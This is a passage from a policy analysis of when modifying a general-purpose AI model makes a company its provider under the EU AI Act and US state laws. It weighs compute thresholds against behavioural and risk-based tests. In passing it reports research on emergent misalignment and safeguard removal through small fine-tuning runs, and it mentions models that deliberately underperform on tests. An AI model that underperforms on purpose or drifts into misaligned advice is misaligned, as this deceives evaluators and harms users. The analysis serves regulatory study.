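American legislators have mostly used absolute thresholds. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications that the developer applies to an earlier model. A model trained with 8 × 10²⁵ operations would therefore exceed the threshold after another 2.5 × 10²⁵, although the addition is 31% of the original compute and would not meet the European criterion.

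SB 53 defines a frontier developer by the computing power that the person has used or intends to use, so a company that adds a small amount of training to somebody else's frontier model probably falls outside the definition and may have no duties. The bank would fall outside the definition in any case, since training its base model took less than a tenth of 10²⁶ operations.

SB 53 also requires frontier developers to publish a transparency report before or when they release a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one, a test that does not depend on compute. The law does not define this phrase, so developers must judge for themselves whether an important change that takes little compute, such as removing a safeguard, requires a new report. The Commission avoids this question by treating a developer's later versions of a model as the same model, but it expects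 the developer to keep the documentation up to date.

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million of compute to train, as well as models distilled from them at a cost of more than $5 million. That wording would have included some distilled models that use little compute by the EU's method of counting. The governor signed the bill that December, after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's law.

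The federal government had also used a threshold of 10²⁶ operations in a January 2025 export rule that restricted the transfer of unpublished model weights to other countries. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was withdrawing the rule.

### Large effects from little compute

Compute is a weak indicator of how much a modification affects a model, which limits any test based on it. Morris and colleagues greatly improved a model's mathematics with about 10¹⁸ FLOP of reinforcement learning, less than 1/30,000 of the lower of the Commission's two fallback figures. Short fine-tuning runs can also cause emergent misalignment or remove safeguards, and steering can change behaviour without any training.

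Endal and colleagues, who work in compliance or advise companies on it, make the same objection. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, argues more broadly that compute thresholds may soon become a poor guide to risk as distillation, fine-tuning and small specialised models improve. The rule can also cover changes that have little effect. A company that trained a model on another 5 trillion tokens of ordinary text would be above the line even if the model improved only slightly.

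The Commission treats one third as only an indication, and the underlying test is whether the model has changed significantly. In principle, a regulator could therefore find that a company had become a provider even if it had used far less compute. But the Commission's own explanations are inconsistent. In its general questions and answers, it writes that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", specifically when they use more than a third of the original compute. Its guidelines explicitly allow exceptions on both sides of the separate threshold for whether a model is general-purpose, but the section on modifiers has no such passage.

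Endal and colleagues describe two ways for companies to deal with this uncertainty. A cautious company can document every modification as if it were a provider. A less cautious one can assume that it has a provider's duties only if it crosses the compute threshold or clearly changes the model's behaviour, generality or risks, though it may have to defend that decision. For the bank, documenting the adapter would take little extra effort, since its engineers need most of the same information for their own work.

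### When the original compute is unknown

Modifiers often have to guess the number the calculation depends on. Endal and colleagues list poor information from developers among the main practical problems, and some developers of open-weight models are exempt from supplying documentation.

The fallback figures make the rule stricter for anyone who doesn't know how much compute was used to train the original model. The actual threshold for the bank's model is 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but a company that can't estimate the original compute must use 3.3 × 10²², which is 63 times lower. If it spent 5 × 10²² FLOP on further training, it would meet the criterion only because the original developer had kept the figure secret. The Commission reduces this problem by requiring modifiers to estimate the figure if they can. For many open-weight models, the number of parameters and training tokens is public, and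 the calculation takes one line.

Other estimates are less reliable. In December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that public estimates of the training compute of Claude models had typically been too high. An overestimate benefits the modifier by raising the line. If a company believed that a model had taken 1.26 × 10²⁵ FLOP when it had taken half that, it would set the line at 4.2 × 10²⁴. It could then use 3 × 10²⁴, or 48% of the model's actual training compute, and wrongly conclude that it was not a provider. Kaplan was writing about closed models, which outsiders can't download, so his remark shows that informed observers can be wrong but doesn't indicate how far off estimates for open models are.

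### More training after release

The European Commission expected few companies to meet the compute criterion when it published the guidelines. It called the criterion "primarily forward-looking" because companies may later use more compute to modify models. Cursor released Composer 2 eight months after the guidelines. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Cursor built the successor, Composer 2.5, the same way, again starting from Kimi's open weights.

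Two products from one company show that the rule can apply in practice, though they don't establish a general trend. Other companies that want a specialised model have the same reason to start from open weights and invest heavily in reinforcement learning. The original developers are also doing more of this training, which increases the original compute and raises the threshold. The number of new providers therefore depends on whether the compute used for modifications grows faster than the compute used for the original models.

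The fixed figures become outdated more easily. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, expected tens of models to pass the threshold for systemic risk within months and noted that the Commission had not committed to updating it. The higher fallback figure for modifiers is a third of this threshold, so it would also rise tenfold if the Commission raised the threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP.

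A company might also make several changes that each use less than one third of the original compute. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) advises companies to track all their modifications, because together they could produce a new model. Three rounds of training at 20% of the original compute would add up to 60%. But if three different companies each did one round and passed the model on, none of them would exceed one third. The last company's customers would receive a model with 60% more training compute than the original, but no new provider would be responsible for documenting it.

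### Who is responsible below the line

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models define only one role, that of provider. If the bank is not the provider of its modified model, the original developer is still the provider of the original, but it did not train the adapter and may not know that it exists. The Commission considers only modifications above the threshold unforeseeable, which suggests that the developer of a systemic-risk model should anticipate smaller ones. Developers of other models have no duty to assess systemic risk, so nobody has to document the adapter's effect on the bank's 70-billion-parameter model under these rules.

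The bank still has duties as the provider and deployer of a chatbot system, including telling customers that they are dealing with an AI. These duties may be enough for a cautious banking assistant. They are less suitable for a company that modifies a model and publishes only the weights, because the company may not provide any system the duties could apply to.

Endal and colleagues describe two companies that had to work out their roles. An IT firm sold a platform of chatbots under its own brand. The chatbots were based on OpenAI's GPT-4, and the firm had only changed the prompts and added document retrieval. It concluded that it had not become the provider of a general-purpose model, but decided to keep technical documentation anyway. Unique AI, a Swiss company, sells AI agents to banks and insurers for tasks such as investment research. It also used prompts and retrieval, and did not train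 models on clients' data. After getting a legal opinion, it regarded itself as a distributor for most of its clients and left the duties for the model to the original developers.

Both conclusions easily fit the one-third rule, since neither company used any training compute. But these are the companies' own assessments, not decisions by a regulator or court. The IT firm also relied partly on the argument that its changes did not significantly alter the model's risk, so its position would be less secure if a regulator disagreed.

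### The case for a simple rule

The Commission knows that compute is an imperfect measure, but argues that many companies must decide whether they are providers and need a criterion they can check easily. Compute combines the size of the model and the amount of data in one figure, which a company can usually work out from its own records. When the AI Office drafted the rule, it considered capability tests too immature to replace compute.

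The Commission also wants to keep the burden low for European businesses, many of which modify existing models instead of developing their own. A spokesperson told journalists that companies making only small modifications "should not be unduly burdened" with all of a provider's obligations, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*. This helps the bank, because an engineer can establish in a few minutes that its adapter is millions of times too small, whereas testing the adapter's effects might take weeks and leave room for argument.

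This is a good reason to use compute to find the few companies that have largely retrained a model, such as Cursor, but a weaker one for treating every change below the line as insignificant. The bank's calculation would be the same if it had trained its adapter on reckless investment advice. The Commission has said that it may change its approach as technology and the market develop, and in the meantime it can clarify difficult cases informally. According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, the AI Office has so far relied mainly on technical discussions with companies and expects to use its formal powers when these are not enough.

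## Tests based on changes in behaviour or risk

A regulator could judge a change only by its effect on the model, regardless of the technique or computing power used. There is little reason to demand new documentation if the bank's model answers much as it did before, but somebody should be responsible if the model has become dangerous, however little computing power the change took. This approach is closest to the purpose of the law, but the regulator has to decide which behaviour matters, how to measure it and how much change is too much.

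The most detailed proposal for the EU is a study for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service. Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, describe two ways to measure a change in behaviour directly and one way to estimate it from facts about the modification. They regard setting thresholds as a policy decision and set none, and they report no experiments on modified models. The study does not represent the Commission's position.

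### Comparing capability profiles

*A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) sets out the first method, which scores the original and the altered model on four broad abilities: attention and search, comprehension and expression, learning and abstraction, and quantitative and logical reasoning. The paper recommends testing models on ADeLe, a collection of more than 16,000 questions from existing benchmarks. A language model has rated how much of each ability every question requires.

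To score one ability, the tester groups the questions by the level of that ability they demand and finds the level at which the model answers half of them correctly. At each level, the tester discards questions that demand more of some other ability, because a model might fail those for lack of the other ability. Burden and colleagues want to tie the levels to human performance, so that one person in 1,000 could solve a question at level 3 and one in 100,000 a question at level 5. Checking level 5 directly would require testing about 100,000 people, so they suggest extrapolating from easier questions.

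Pacchiardi and colleagues then add up the differences between the two models:

d = |C₁ − C₁′| + |C₂ − C₂′| + |C₃ − C₃′| + |C₄ − C₄′|

Here C₁ to C₄ are the original model's scores and C₁′ to C₄′ are the altered model's. If the bank's model scores 3.6, 3.9, 3.7 and 3.5 before a change and 3.6, 3.8, 3.7 and 3.3 afterwards, the distance is 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3. Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer this sum to the largest single difference, here 0.2, because successive changes in the same direction add up. If three companies in turn each move a model by 0.3 in the same direction, the last version is 0.9 from the original. A regulator would notice this only by comparing the last version with the original instead of with its immediate predecessor.

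Burden and colleagues' average scores for existing models give a sense of scale:

| Model | Average level across the abilities |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) | 2.35 |
| Llama 3.2 (90 billion parameters) | 3.63 |
| Llama 3.1 (405 billion parameters) | 3.73 |
| GPT-4o | 3.90 |
| OpenAI o1 | 5.33 |

The averages of the two largest Llama models differ by only 0.1, so the distance between them over four abilities could be as small as 0.4, although one has more than four times as many parameters as the other. GPT-4o and o1 are at least 5.7 apart. A threshold of 1 is far below that gap, but under it the two Llama models could still count as the same model, even though they were released separately. A short distance shows that two models have similar abilities, but it doesn't show that one was derived from the other.

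The method may also miss the kind of change the bank wants to make, which is to what its model tends to do rather than what it can do. An adapter trained on cautious advice and one trained on reckless advice might both leave the four scores almost unchanged. This seems to happen in practice, since Costa and Vicente's models became much less aligned without a detectable loss of general knowledge. Pacchiardi and colleagues acknowledge that a model's tendencies, and therefore its risks, can change while its capabilities stay the same. They suggest adding a profile of tendencies but leave it to future work.

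### Comparing answers one by one

The second method compares the two models' answers to individual multiple-choice questions. Pacchiardi and colleagues use a measure called CAPA, which Goel and colleagues developed. It corrects for the agreement one would expect between two unrelated models of the same accuracy:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than between independent models. Suppose the original and altered models each answer 80% of a set of four-option questions correctly and choose the same option 90% of the time. By chance, both would be right on 64% of the questions and would share the same wrong answer on about 1.3%, so

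κ = (0.90 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653) ≈ 0.71

The models have the same accuracy, but the measure shows that they don't always give the same answers.

That example counts only the option each model chooses. The full version also uses the probability a model gives to every option, which Goel and colleagues found more informative. But this version can give a model a κ of 0 when it is compared with an exact copy of itself. For example, if a model always gives 70% to the right option and 10% to each of three wrong ones, its observed agreement with the copy is 0.7² + 3 × 0.1² = 0.52. The chance agreement is also 0.52, so κ is 0. A regulator using a fixed threshold could therefore classify an unaltered copy of an uncertain model as a new model. Comparing the original with itself first and using the result as the baseline would be safer.

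Profiles and individual answers can lead to opposite conclusions. After a change, a model might get different questions right but the same share at every level of difficulty, which would leave its profile unchanged. Another might give the same answers up to a certain level but do much better at the next, which would change its profile. Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer profiles because the law defines general-purpose models by their breadth, and comparing answers across every relevant field would take an impractical number of benchmarks.

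The bank's case supports comparing answers. A tester could write investment questions in which one option recommends a share and another refers the customer to an adviser, then count how often the choice changes. This would still be an imperfect test of a chatbot that writes its own replies. Goel and colleagues suggested a way to apply the measure to answers that are not multiple-choice, but did not test it.

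Pacchiardi and colleagues also exclude some changes before measuring anything. They class better prompts, access to tools and activation steering as techniques that do not modify the model. They count LoRA, training bias terms and training soft prompts as fine-tuning, although soft prompts leave the original parameters unchanged. Their test therefore covers the bank's adapter but not its system prompt or run-time steering vector. The saved bias is harder to classify because it changes the model, but no training algorithm produced it. The framework could therefore classify the two versions of the steering vector differently, even though the model gives identical answers with either.

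### Estimating the change from data and compute

Testing every modified model is expensive, so the third method estimates the change in behaviour from facts about the modification. Possible indicators are the modification's cost and strength, the computing power used, and the amount and variety of data. Not all of them apply to every technique. For compression by quantisation, Pacchiardi and colleagues consider only strength useful, measured for example by the number of bits per parameter.

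They propose experiments to test whether such indicators work. A researcher would apply one technique at different strengths to several models, measure the distance between each model's capability profiles before and after, and check whether the indicators predict that distance. For instance, the researcher could compress GPT-2, OPT-1.3B and LLaMA-7B to eight, six and four bits. If the number of bits predicted the distance well, a regulator could convert a limit on behavioural change into a limit on compression.

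Pacchiardi and colleagues expect the relationship to differ between techniques, since LoRA needs less compute than full fine-tuning, and between adding and removing skills, since removing them is easier. They also doubt that developers will soon be able to guarantee in advance how far a given amount of fine-tuning can change a model. An indicator based only on the amount of data or compute would also not capture differences in the data's content, such as that between Costa and Vicente's secure and insecure code.

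### The compute and consequence scanning test

Hacker and Holweg combine the Commission's one-third rule with a review of risk. Under their compute and consequence scanning test, a company becomes the provider of a modified model if it exceeds the compute threshold or the review finds a major risk. In either case, the company can avoid this status by producing extensive evidence to the contrary.

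The review comes from failure mode and effects analysis, a method engineers use to list the ways a product could fail and rank them by severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection. The bank's staff might consider whether the chatbot could invent a fee, recommend an unsuitable fund or give worse answers in Spanish, and who would suffer in each case.

Hacker and Holweg considered two simpler tests. One, a pure risk test, would treat every fine-tuned model as substantially modified until the company that fine-tuned it had tested it thoroughly and shown that its risks were essentially unchanged. They think this fits the logic of the AI Act, but many companies that adapt models lack the staff and equipment for such testing.

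A pure compute test is much easier to apply. The Act's explicit rule on modifiers covers only high-risk systems, which gives some support for exempting most other companies. But under a pure compute test, a company could fine-tune a powerful model on hate speech with very little compute, and nobody would have to assess the result. Compute also doesn't measure the effect of prompts, filters or retrieved documents. Hacker and Holweg accept a threshold as high as one third only because the review of consequences is meant to find dangerous changes that use little compute.

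Their conclusions for common techniques are mostly presumptions with exceptions:

| Change | Usual result | Exception |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | Company is not a provider | Sources that create a major risk, such as nuclear safety documents |
| System prompt | Company is not a provider | Instructions to produce hate speech, deception or violations of privacy |
| Light fine-tuning | Company is not a provider | Biased or extreme data, or signs of emergent misalignment |
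| Reinforcement learning from human or AI ratings | Company is a provider | Testing shows that the risks are stable |

Hacker and Holweg give the example of a company's AI assistant that retrieves an outdated maintenance manual and gives instructions that injure a worker. The harm is serious, but they would not make the company a model provider, because the tests that the Act requires for the most powerful models would often compare the answer with the database and so miss an error in the database. Liability law also already gives the company a reason to keep its manuals up to date. They would make an exception only for truly catastrophic risks. Whether a risk is "major" in their sense therefore depends partly on whether a model provider's duties would help, which makes the outcome harder to predict.

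They reach a different result for a company that fine-tunes a model on news reports and finds that it falsely accuses a real person of a crime. The company becomes a provider, even if it used little compute, because the data contained accusations against named people and a review should have revealed the danger. An increase in any significant risk covered by the Act triggers the basic duties of a model provider, but the heavier duties apply only if the systemic risk changes.

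None of the bank's four versions would normally make the bank a provider under this test. Hacker and Holweg don't discuss steering vectors, but if consequences are what matter, there is no reason to treat the run-time vector differently from the saved bias. If the bank trained its adapter on reckless investment advice, or told the model to give such advice in a system prompt, a regulator would have a good argument for treating the bank as a provider.

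The training technique still matters in one respect. Suppose the bank trained an adapter of the same size by having employees rate answers and rewarding the cautious ones. Hacker and Holweg would presume a substantial modification, because this kind of training can change how a model weighs competing values. The bank would then have to rebut this presumption with tests. The presumption would not apply if the bank had trained the adapter on 5,000 written examples, even if both adapters produced similar answers.

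A larger weakness is that the review depends on foresight. An employee who read the bad car-maintenance advice in Wang and colleagues' experiment is unlikely to have predicted that the model would suggest a bank robbery. The company has to test the model to find such effects. Hacker and Holweg recommend running the same tests on the original and modified models and analysing the differences. But if every company has to do this, their test becomes almost as burdensome as the pure risk test they rejected.

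### Changed models under the Code of Practice

The EU already has a test based on effects for developers that change their own most powerful models. It is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. The relevant part, reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, applies only to providers of models with systemic risk, which its drafters assumed would be about 5 to 15 companies. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that the Code is voluntary and that providers may demonstrate compliance in other ways.

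A provider that signs the Code carries out a full risk assessment before it releases a model. It identifies and analyses the systemic risks, decides whether they are acceptable, and reduces them if they are not. It explains its decision in a report to the AI Office and describes the foreseeable conditions under which its reasoning would no longer hold.

The provider must update the report, and repeat the assessment, if it has reasonable grounds to believe that this reasoning "has been materially undermined". The Code's examples include material changes in:

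- the model's capabilities, its propensities (what it tends to do) or its affordances (such as the tools it can use), for instance after further training or an increase in the computing power used for answers
- the way people use the model or build it into systems
- what is known about its risks, because of a serious incident or better testing methods

A model can therefore need a new assessment even if it hasn't been altered, and fine-tuning a model doesn't always require one. A provider that deliberately changes a model must finish any required assessment before releasing the new version, but it doesn't have to repeat parts of an earlier assessment that are still appropriate. It must also send an updated report on its most capable models at least every six months, unless an exception applies, for example because a model's capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed.

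A provider can do less if a model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model must have passed a full assessment or have been on the market before the Code was published, and the provider must know enough about it. The other model must meet three conditions. The provider must not foresee any materially different way for it to cause the risk. Its scores on short tests of general and dangerous capabilities must be no higher than the reference model's, apart from negligible or harmless increases. There must also be no known difference in capabilities, propensities or safeguards that could materially increase the risk.

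If a model meets these conditions for a particular risk, the provider doesn't need outside evaluators for that risk. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, gives the example of a company that trains three sizes of model at once. If the company demonstrates that the largest is safe and applies similar safeguards to the smaller ones, it can do much less work on those. But the third condition gives limited protection against unexpected changes in behaviour, because a provider can know of a difference only if it has looked for one.

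These rules do not apply to the bank, but the developer of a systemic-risk model might make the same four changes. The developer would have to consider whether the model's greater caution about investments affected the developer's conclusions about the risks the Code specifies, which are weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. It probably would not in any of the four versions, so the earlier assessment would still be valid. If a steering vector also made the model more willing to help with weapons, the developer would need a new assessment before release, even though no stored parameter had changed.

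The Code does not require anyone to decide whether the changed model is new. The Commission generally treats a developer's later versions as the same model, but a version can still need a fresh assessment. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies somebody else's model either becomes a provider or has no duties for the model. Hacker and Holweg propose a middle category, in which a company that makes a substantial modification would assess its risks in advance but would have fewer duties than the provider of a new model.

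### Who pays for testing and which tests count

In most of these proposals, the company that changes the model also has to test it. Testing can require only modest computation and still use more than the change itself. Suppose the bank runs its 70-billion-parameter model on ADeLe's 16,000 questions, with 500 tokens for each question and its answer combined. This takes about 1.1 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, or twice that to test both the original and the altered model. The bank used at most 8.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to train its adapter.

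Expert time is probably the larger expense. Under the Code of Practice, evaluators should have relevant qualifications, such as a doctorate or three years' experience, and at least 20 working days for most systemic risks. This is reasonable for a handful of leading developers but disproportionate for a cautious banking assistant.

The choice of test questions can determine the result. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026) includes a report on a fine-tuned model whose rate of recommending urgent medical care fell from 29.0% to 10.8%. A test of medical knowledge might miss this, because a model can correctly identify the symptoms of an emergency and still not recommend urgent care. The report treats the fall as evidence for a legal decision, since the Act's definition of substantial modification contains no numerical threshold.

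Burden and colleagues want testers to fix the temperature, prompt format and available tools in advance, and to watch for leaked test questions and models that deliberately underperform. Testing the bank's model without its system prompt would miss the entire effect of the first version. Burden and colleagues also warn that companies could exploit small differences in scores near a threshold. Companies that choose their own benchmarks can avoid those that are sensitive to their changes. A regulator could reduce this problem by prescribing a common set of tests and adding others for the field in which the company uses the model.

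### Random variation between training runs

A company can train a model twice with the same data and settings and get different results, because chance affects details such as the order of the examples and the starting values of new parameters. In *One Checkpoint, Many Runs*, Choi, Kang and Ahn (2026) fine-tuned nine language models to recognise answers containing invented information. They trained each model 59 times with each of four amounts of data, for 2,124 runs in all. With one model and 2,000 examples, most runs scored about 0.97, but roughly one in five fell below the required standard, and several did little better than guessing.

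A model from this set-up would pass a single test four times out of five, and the result would not reveal the failure rate. Published documentation rarely provides enough information to estimate it. Choi and colleagues examined the pages describing 300 fine-tuned models on the sharing site Hugging Face. Only three pages included results from more than one training run, and none included how often training failed.

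Their experiments concern detectors of invented information rather than chatbots, but misalignment also varies between runs. Three of the models that Schreiber and Goldstein trained on insecure code showed misalignment in only one of two runs. Under a test based on behaviour, two companies that did the same thing could therefore have different legal duties. The bank would face this uncertainty each time it retrained its adapter. Its steering vector is more predictable, because averaging the same activations always gives the same vector.

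Choi and colleagues suggest that whoever trains the model should publish how many runs they made, how many failed and an upper limit on the probability of failure. A company would need 59 successful runs in a row to be 95% confident that the failure rate was below 5%, because if the true rate were 5%, the chance of 59 straight successes would be 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%. Training the bank's adapter 59 times would take about 5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, a tiny fraction of the original training, but each resulting model would also need testing.

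The company that trains the model can count the failures most easily, while its customers bear the consequences if the model is bad. This is a good reason to make the company pay, but a regulator still has to decide whether to judge the training method as a whole or only the model the company releases.

### Prompts that change behaviour as much as training

If only the effect matters, a system prompt should count as much as an adapter that produces the same behaviour. Otherwise companies can choose whichever technique the law treats more leniently. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) describes how the user of a high-risk system might adjust its prompts instead of fine-tuning the model, then argue that the modification was not substantial, even if both methods would have the same effect. Prompting also outperformed LoRA and steering on average in AxBench, so exempting it could exempt the most effective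 method.

A regulator could treat prompts and training alike without counting every customer who types a question as a modifier, if it included only standing instructions that a company applies to all its customers. Pacchiardi and colleagues exclude prompts because prompts change the model's input, not the model itself. This is a coherent definition of a model, but it gives no reason to think customers are safer.

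A better argument for treating prompts differently is that the duties that follow don't fit them well. Someone who writes a three-sentence prompt has no training data to summarise, and anyone with access can read the prompt and delete it. Rules on chatbots and other AI systems, or on liability, are better suited to most harmful prompts. The Code of Practice can more easily treat prompts and training alike because a material change leads to a new risk assessment, which makes sense for both.

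### What counts as substantial

*Defining AI Models and AI Systems* objects that the word "substantial" only moves the ambiguity, and the same objection applies to each of these tests. Pacchiardi and colleagues don't specify how large the distance must be, Hacker and Holweg rely on "major" risk, and the Code refers to "material" changes. Under any of these tests, a company near the line can't be sure which side it is on.

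Setting a numerical threshold would help only if there were good reasons for the number chosen. Burden and colleagues looked at the related question of how high a model must score to count as general-purpose at all. With a threshold of 3.5 on the average score, 8 of their 15 models would qualify. Four would qualify at 4.0, and only o1 would at 4.5. GPT-4o, which most people would call a general-purpose model, scores 3.90 and would just miss the 4.0 threshold.

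Courts and regulators often clarify words such as "material" through guidance and individual decisions. This could work here if the AI Office published examples of changes it considered substantial and the tests it used. Until then, the uncertainty matters a great deal for a company whose fine-tuning has weakened some safeguards and left others intact, though it matters little for a cautious chatbot, which is far from any plausible threshold.

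## Changed purpose, new branding and planned updates of AI systems

A company can become a provider without changing the model. The AI Act has separate rules for high-risk AI systems, which depend mainly on what a system is for. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives examples such as software that sorts job applicants' CVs and credit scoring that can stop someone from getting a loan. A general chatbot that helps staff write emails is not high-risk, but a company that uses the same chatbot to rank job applicants may become the provider of a high-risk system.

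Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, control the quality of their data, keep technical documentation, make human oversight possible, and ensure the system is accurate and robust. Before release, they must also carry out a conformity assessment, a formal check that the system meets these requirements. The European Commission's *Article 43* page shows that providers do this assessment themselves for most of the listed uses, including hiring and credit scoring. Only some biometric systems need to be assessed by an outside body.

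### How a customer becomes a provider

Article 25 of the Act covers companies that did not build the original system, such as distributors and deployers. As the European Commission's *Article 25* page sets out, such a company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it does any of the following:

- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market or in use.
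- It makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system, and the system remains high-risk.
- It changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that the system becomes high-risk.

A recruitment agency that buys a CV-screening tool and resells it under its own brand becomes the tool's provider under Article 25 of the EU AI Act, even if the tool is unchanged. EU product law has long treated own-brand sellers similarly, since customers rely on the name they see. Article 25 allows a contract to allocate the duties differently, but it is unclear whether such a contract changes who the provider is or only who carries out the duties.

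CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), by the information systems professor Daniel Schnurr, describes a company that licenses a general chatbot system and builds a recruiting tool on it. The tool sends the chatbot a job description, a batch of CVs and a prepared prompt, and returns a ranked shortlist with reasons. Under the rule on changed purpose, the company becomes the provider because it put the system to a high-risk use, whatever technical changes it made.

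*General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) sorts the companies involved into model providers, fine-tuners, integrators and deployers. Article 25 does not follow these categories. A deployer can become a provider without modifying a model, and a company that fine-tunes a model for a harmless use may have no high-risk duties.

### Whose purpose counts

The Act defines intended purpose as the use the provider intends, as stated in its instructions, advertising and technical documentation. This definition works well for a dedicated recruiting tool, but less well for a general tool that employees gradually find new uses for.

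In another of CERRE's examples, a company gives all its staff a general assistant. Personnel staff still rank applicants themselves, but they use the assistant to summarise CVs, and some ask it to systematically compare candidates' skills and experience. Nobody has decided to introduce a screening system. CERRE considers it unclear whether the company has become a provider, and warns that a low threshold would turn many ordinary deployers into providers.

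Under the Act, a provider may conclude that a system that only does preparatory work for a listed use poses no significant risk and is therefore not high-risk. A national authority can overrule this conclusion. The exception does not apply if the system profiles people, which includes automatically evaluating their performance at work. Summarising a CV might count as preparatory, but ranking applicants by their predicted performance would probably be profiling.

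The original provider's marketing also affects whether a system counts as high-risk. In May 2026 the Commission published draft guidelines on this classification. According to datalawgy's *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, if a provider presents a system as broadly applicable, it will count as intended for high-risk uses unless the provider consistently limits or excludes them. A ban in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples promote those uses.

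This could shift responsibility back to the seller. If a chatbot is already high-risk because of how its maker advertises it, a customer who uses it to screen applicants has not given it a new high-risk purpose. The IT firm that Endal and colleagues describe is in a stronger position because it excluded high-risk uses in its policy and limited them technically.

When a customer does become the provider, the original provider is no longer the provider of that specific system but must cooperate with the new one. Since the 2026 amendments, Article 25 has specified that this cooperation includes sufficient technical documentation, information about known limitations and failures, and targeted access for testing. The original provider does not have to provide any of this if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A customer that ignores such a ban has all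 the duties of a provider but no right under this rule to the information it needs to fulfil them.

### What makes a modification substantial

Endal and colleagues regard new branding and new purposes as fairly straightforward, and substantial modification as the difficult case. Under Article 3(23), a change is a substantial modification if it meets three conditions:

1. Somebody changes the AI system after it has gone on the market or into service.
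2. The change was "not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment" by the provider.
3. The change either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or modifies the purpose for which the provider assessed it.

The definition doesn't mention parameters, training or computing power, so the one-third rule for general-purpose models doesn't apply. A new system prompt can meet all three conditions, and a large fine-tuning run might not.

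It is not entirely clear how certain the effect on compliance has to be. The definition requires that the change affects compliance, but the European Commission's *Recital 128* page refers to any change that "may affect" it, such as a new operating system. Under the recital, a company might need a new assessment before it knows whether anything has gone wrong, whereas under the definition it would have to test the system first to find out whether the rule applied. The article takes precedence over the recital if they conflict, but a cautious company would probably follow the recital.

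CERRE applies the definition to a retailer that buys a tool for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The tool has passed a conformity assessment for that purpose.

| What happens next | Is it a substantial modification? |
|---|---|
| The retailer also uses the tool to decide on promotions, adds attendance and performance records, and has it analyse candidates' videos | Probably, unless the assessment anticipated these changes |
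| The retailer uses the unchanged tool for all its advertised jobs | Unclear, because the purpose grows within the same listed use |
| The retailer retrains the tool on the latest 12 months of applications | Unclear, because accuracy may shift between demographic groups |
| The retailer changes the scoring weights and lowers the cut-off in the vendor's settings menu | Unclear, because the risks may change although the code and training data do not |
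| The vendor replaces the underlying general-purpose model | Depends on whether the assessment anticipated such an upgrade |

A small calculation shows why settings can matter. Suppose the tool gives each applicant two marks out of ten and combines them:

score = w × experience + (1 − w) × test result

One applicant has 8 for experience and 5 for the test, and another has 5 and 9. If the weight on experience, w, is 0.6 and the test gets the remaining 0.4, their scores are 6.8 and 6.6, so the more experienced applicant is ahead. If the retailer lowers w to 0.4, the scores become 6.2 and 7.4 and the order reverses. If experience varies with age or sex in the retailer's applicant pool, changing w also changes how the tool treats applicants of different ages or sexes. The retailer has only configured the tool, in the ordinary sense of the word.

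A substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment even if the company keeps the system for its own use. However, CERRE points to the Blue Guide on EU product law, under which a company doesn't have to repeat tests on aspects the modification doesn't affect.

### Changes planned in advance

A provider can avoid repeated assessments by describing future changes in the first one, because the definition covers only changes that the provider did not foresee or plan. For example, a provider could document that it will retrain its CV tool every three months on similar applications, and how it will check the results.

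Article 43 adds an exemption for systems that continue to learn after release. Changes to such a system are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and included them in the technical documentation. Recital 128 also requires the provider to have assessed them. A tool that updates itself from recruiters' feedback could therefore change every day without a new assessment, provided it stays within the limits the provider examined. CERRE notes that learning beyond those limits could create new risks.

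If a regulator read "foreseen" literally, a provider could exempt almost any change by listing it in advance. For example, a provider might mention that customers could lower the cut-off, without examining what would happen if they did, and then argue that the change was foreseen. It makes more sense to require an assessment of each planned change, as the recital does for learning systems.

CERRE also observes that the breadth of the first assessment is a strategic choice. Assessing many possible changes takes the vendor more work at the start but spares its customers work later, because a customer whose change wasn't assessed has to find out whether that change makes it a provider. Vendors of hiring and credit tools carry out these assessments themselves, so no authority has to approve the boundaries they choose.

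A planned change to one system can also cause problems in another. In CERRE's hospital example, one system estimates a patient's risk before surgery, and a second uses this estimate to decide how readily to raise an alarm on the ward afterwards. The first vendor releases a planned update that makes its system more accurate for elderly patients. The alarm system now receives estimates with a different distribution from those its vendor tested, so it may perform worse although nobody has altered it. The risk to patients has changed, perhaps without either vendor making a substantial modification.

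### CERRE's recommendations and the Commission's guidance

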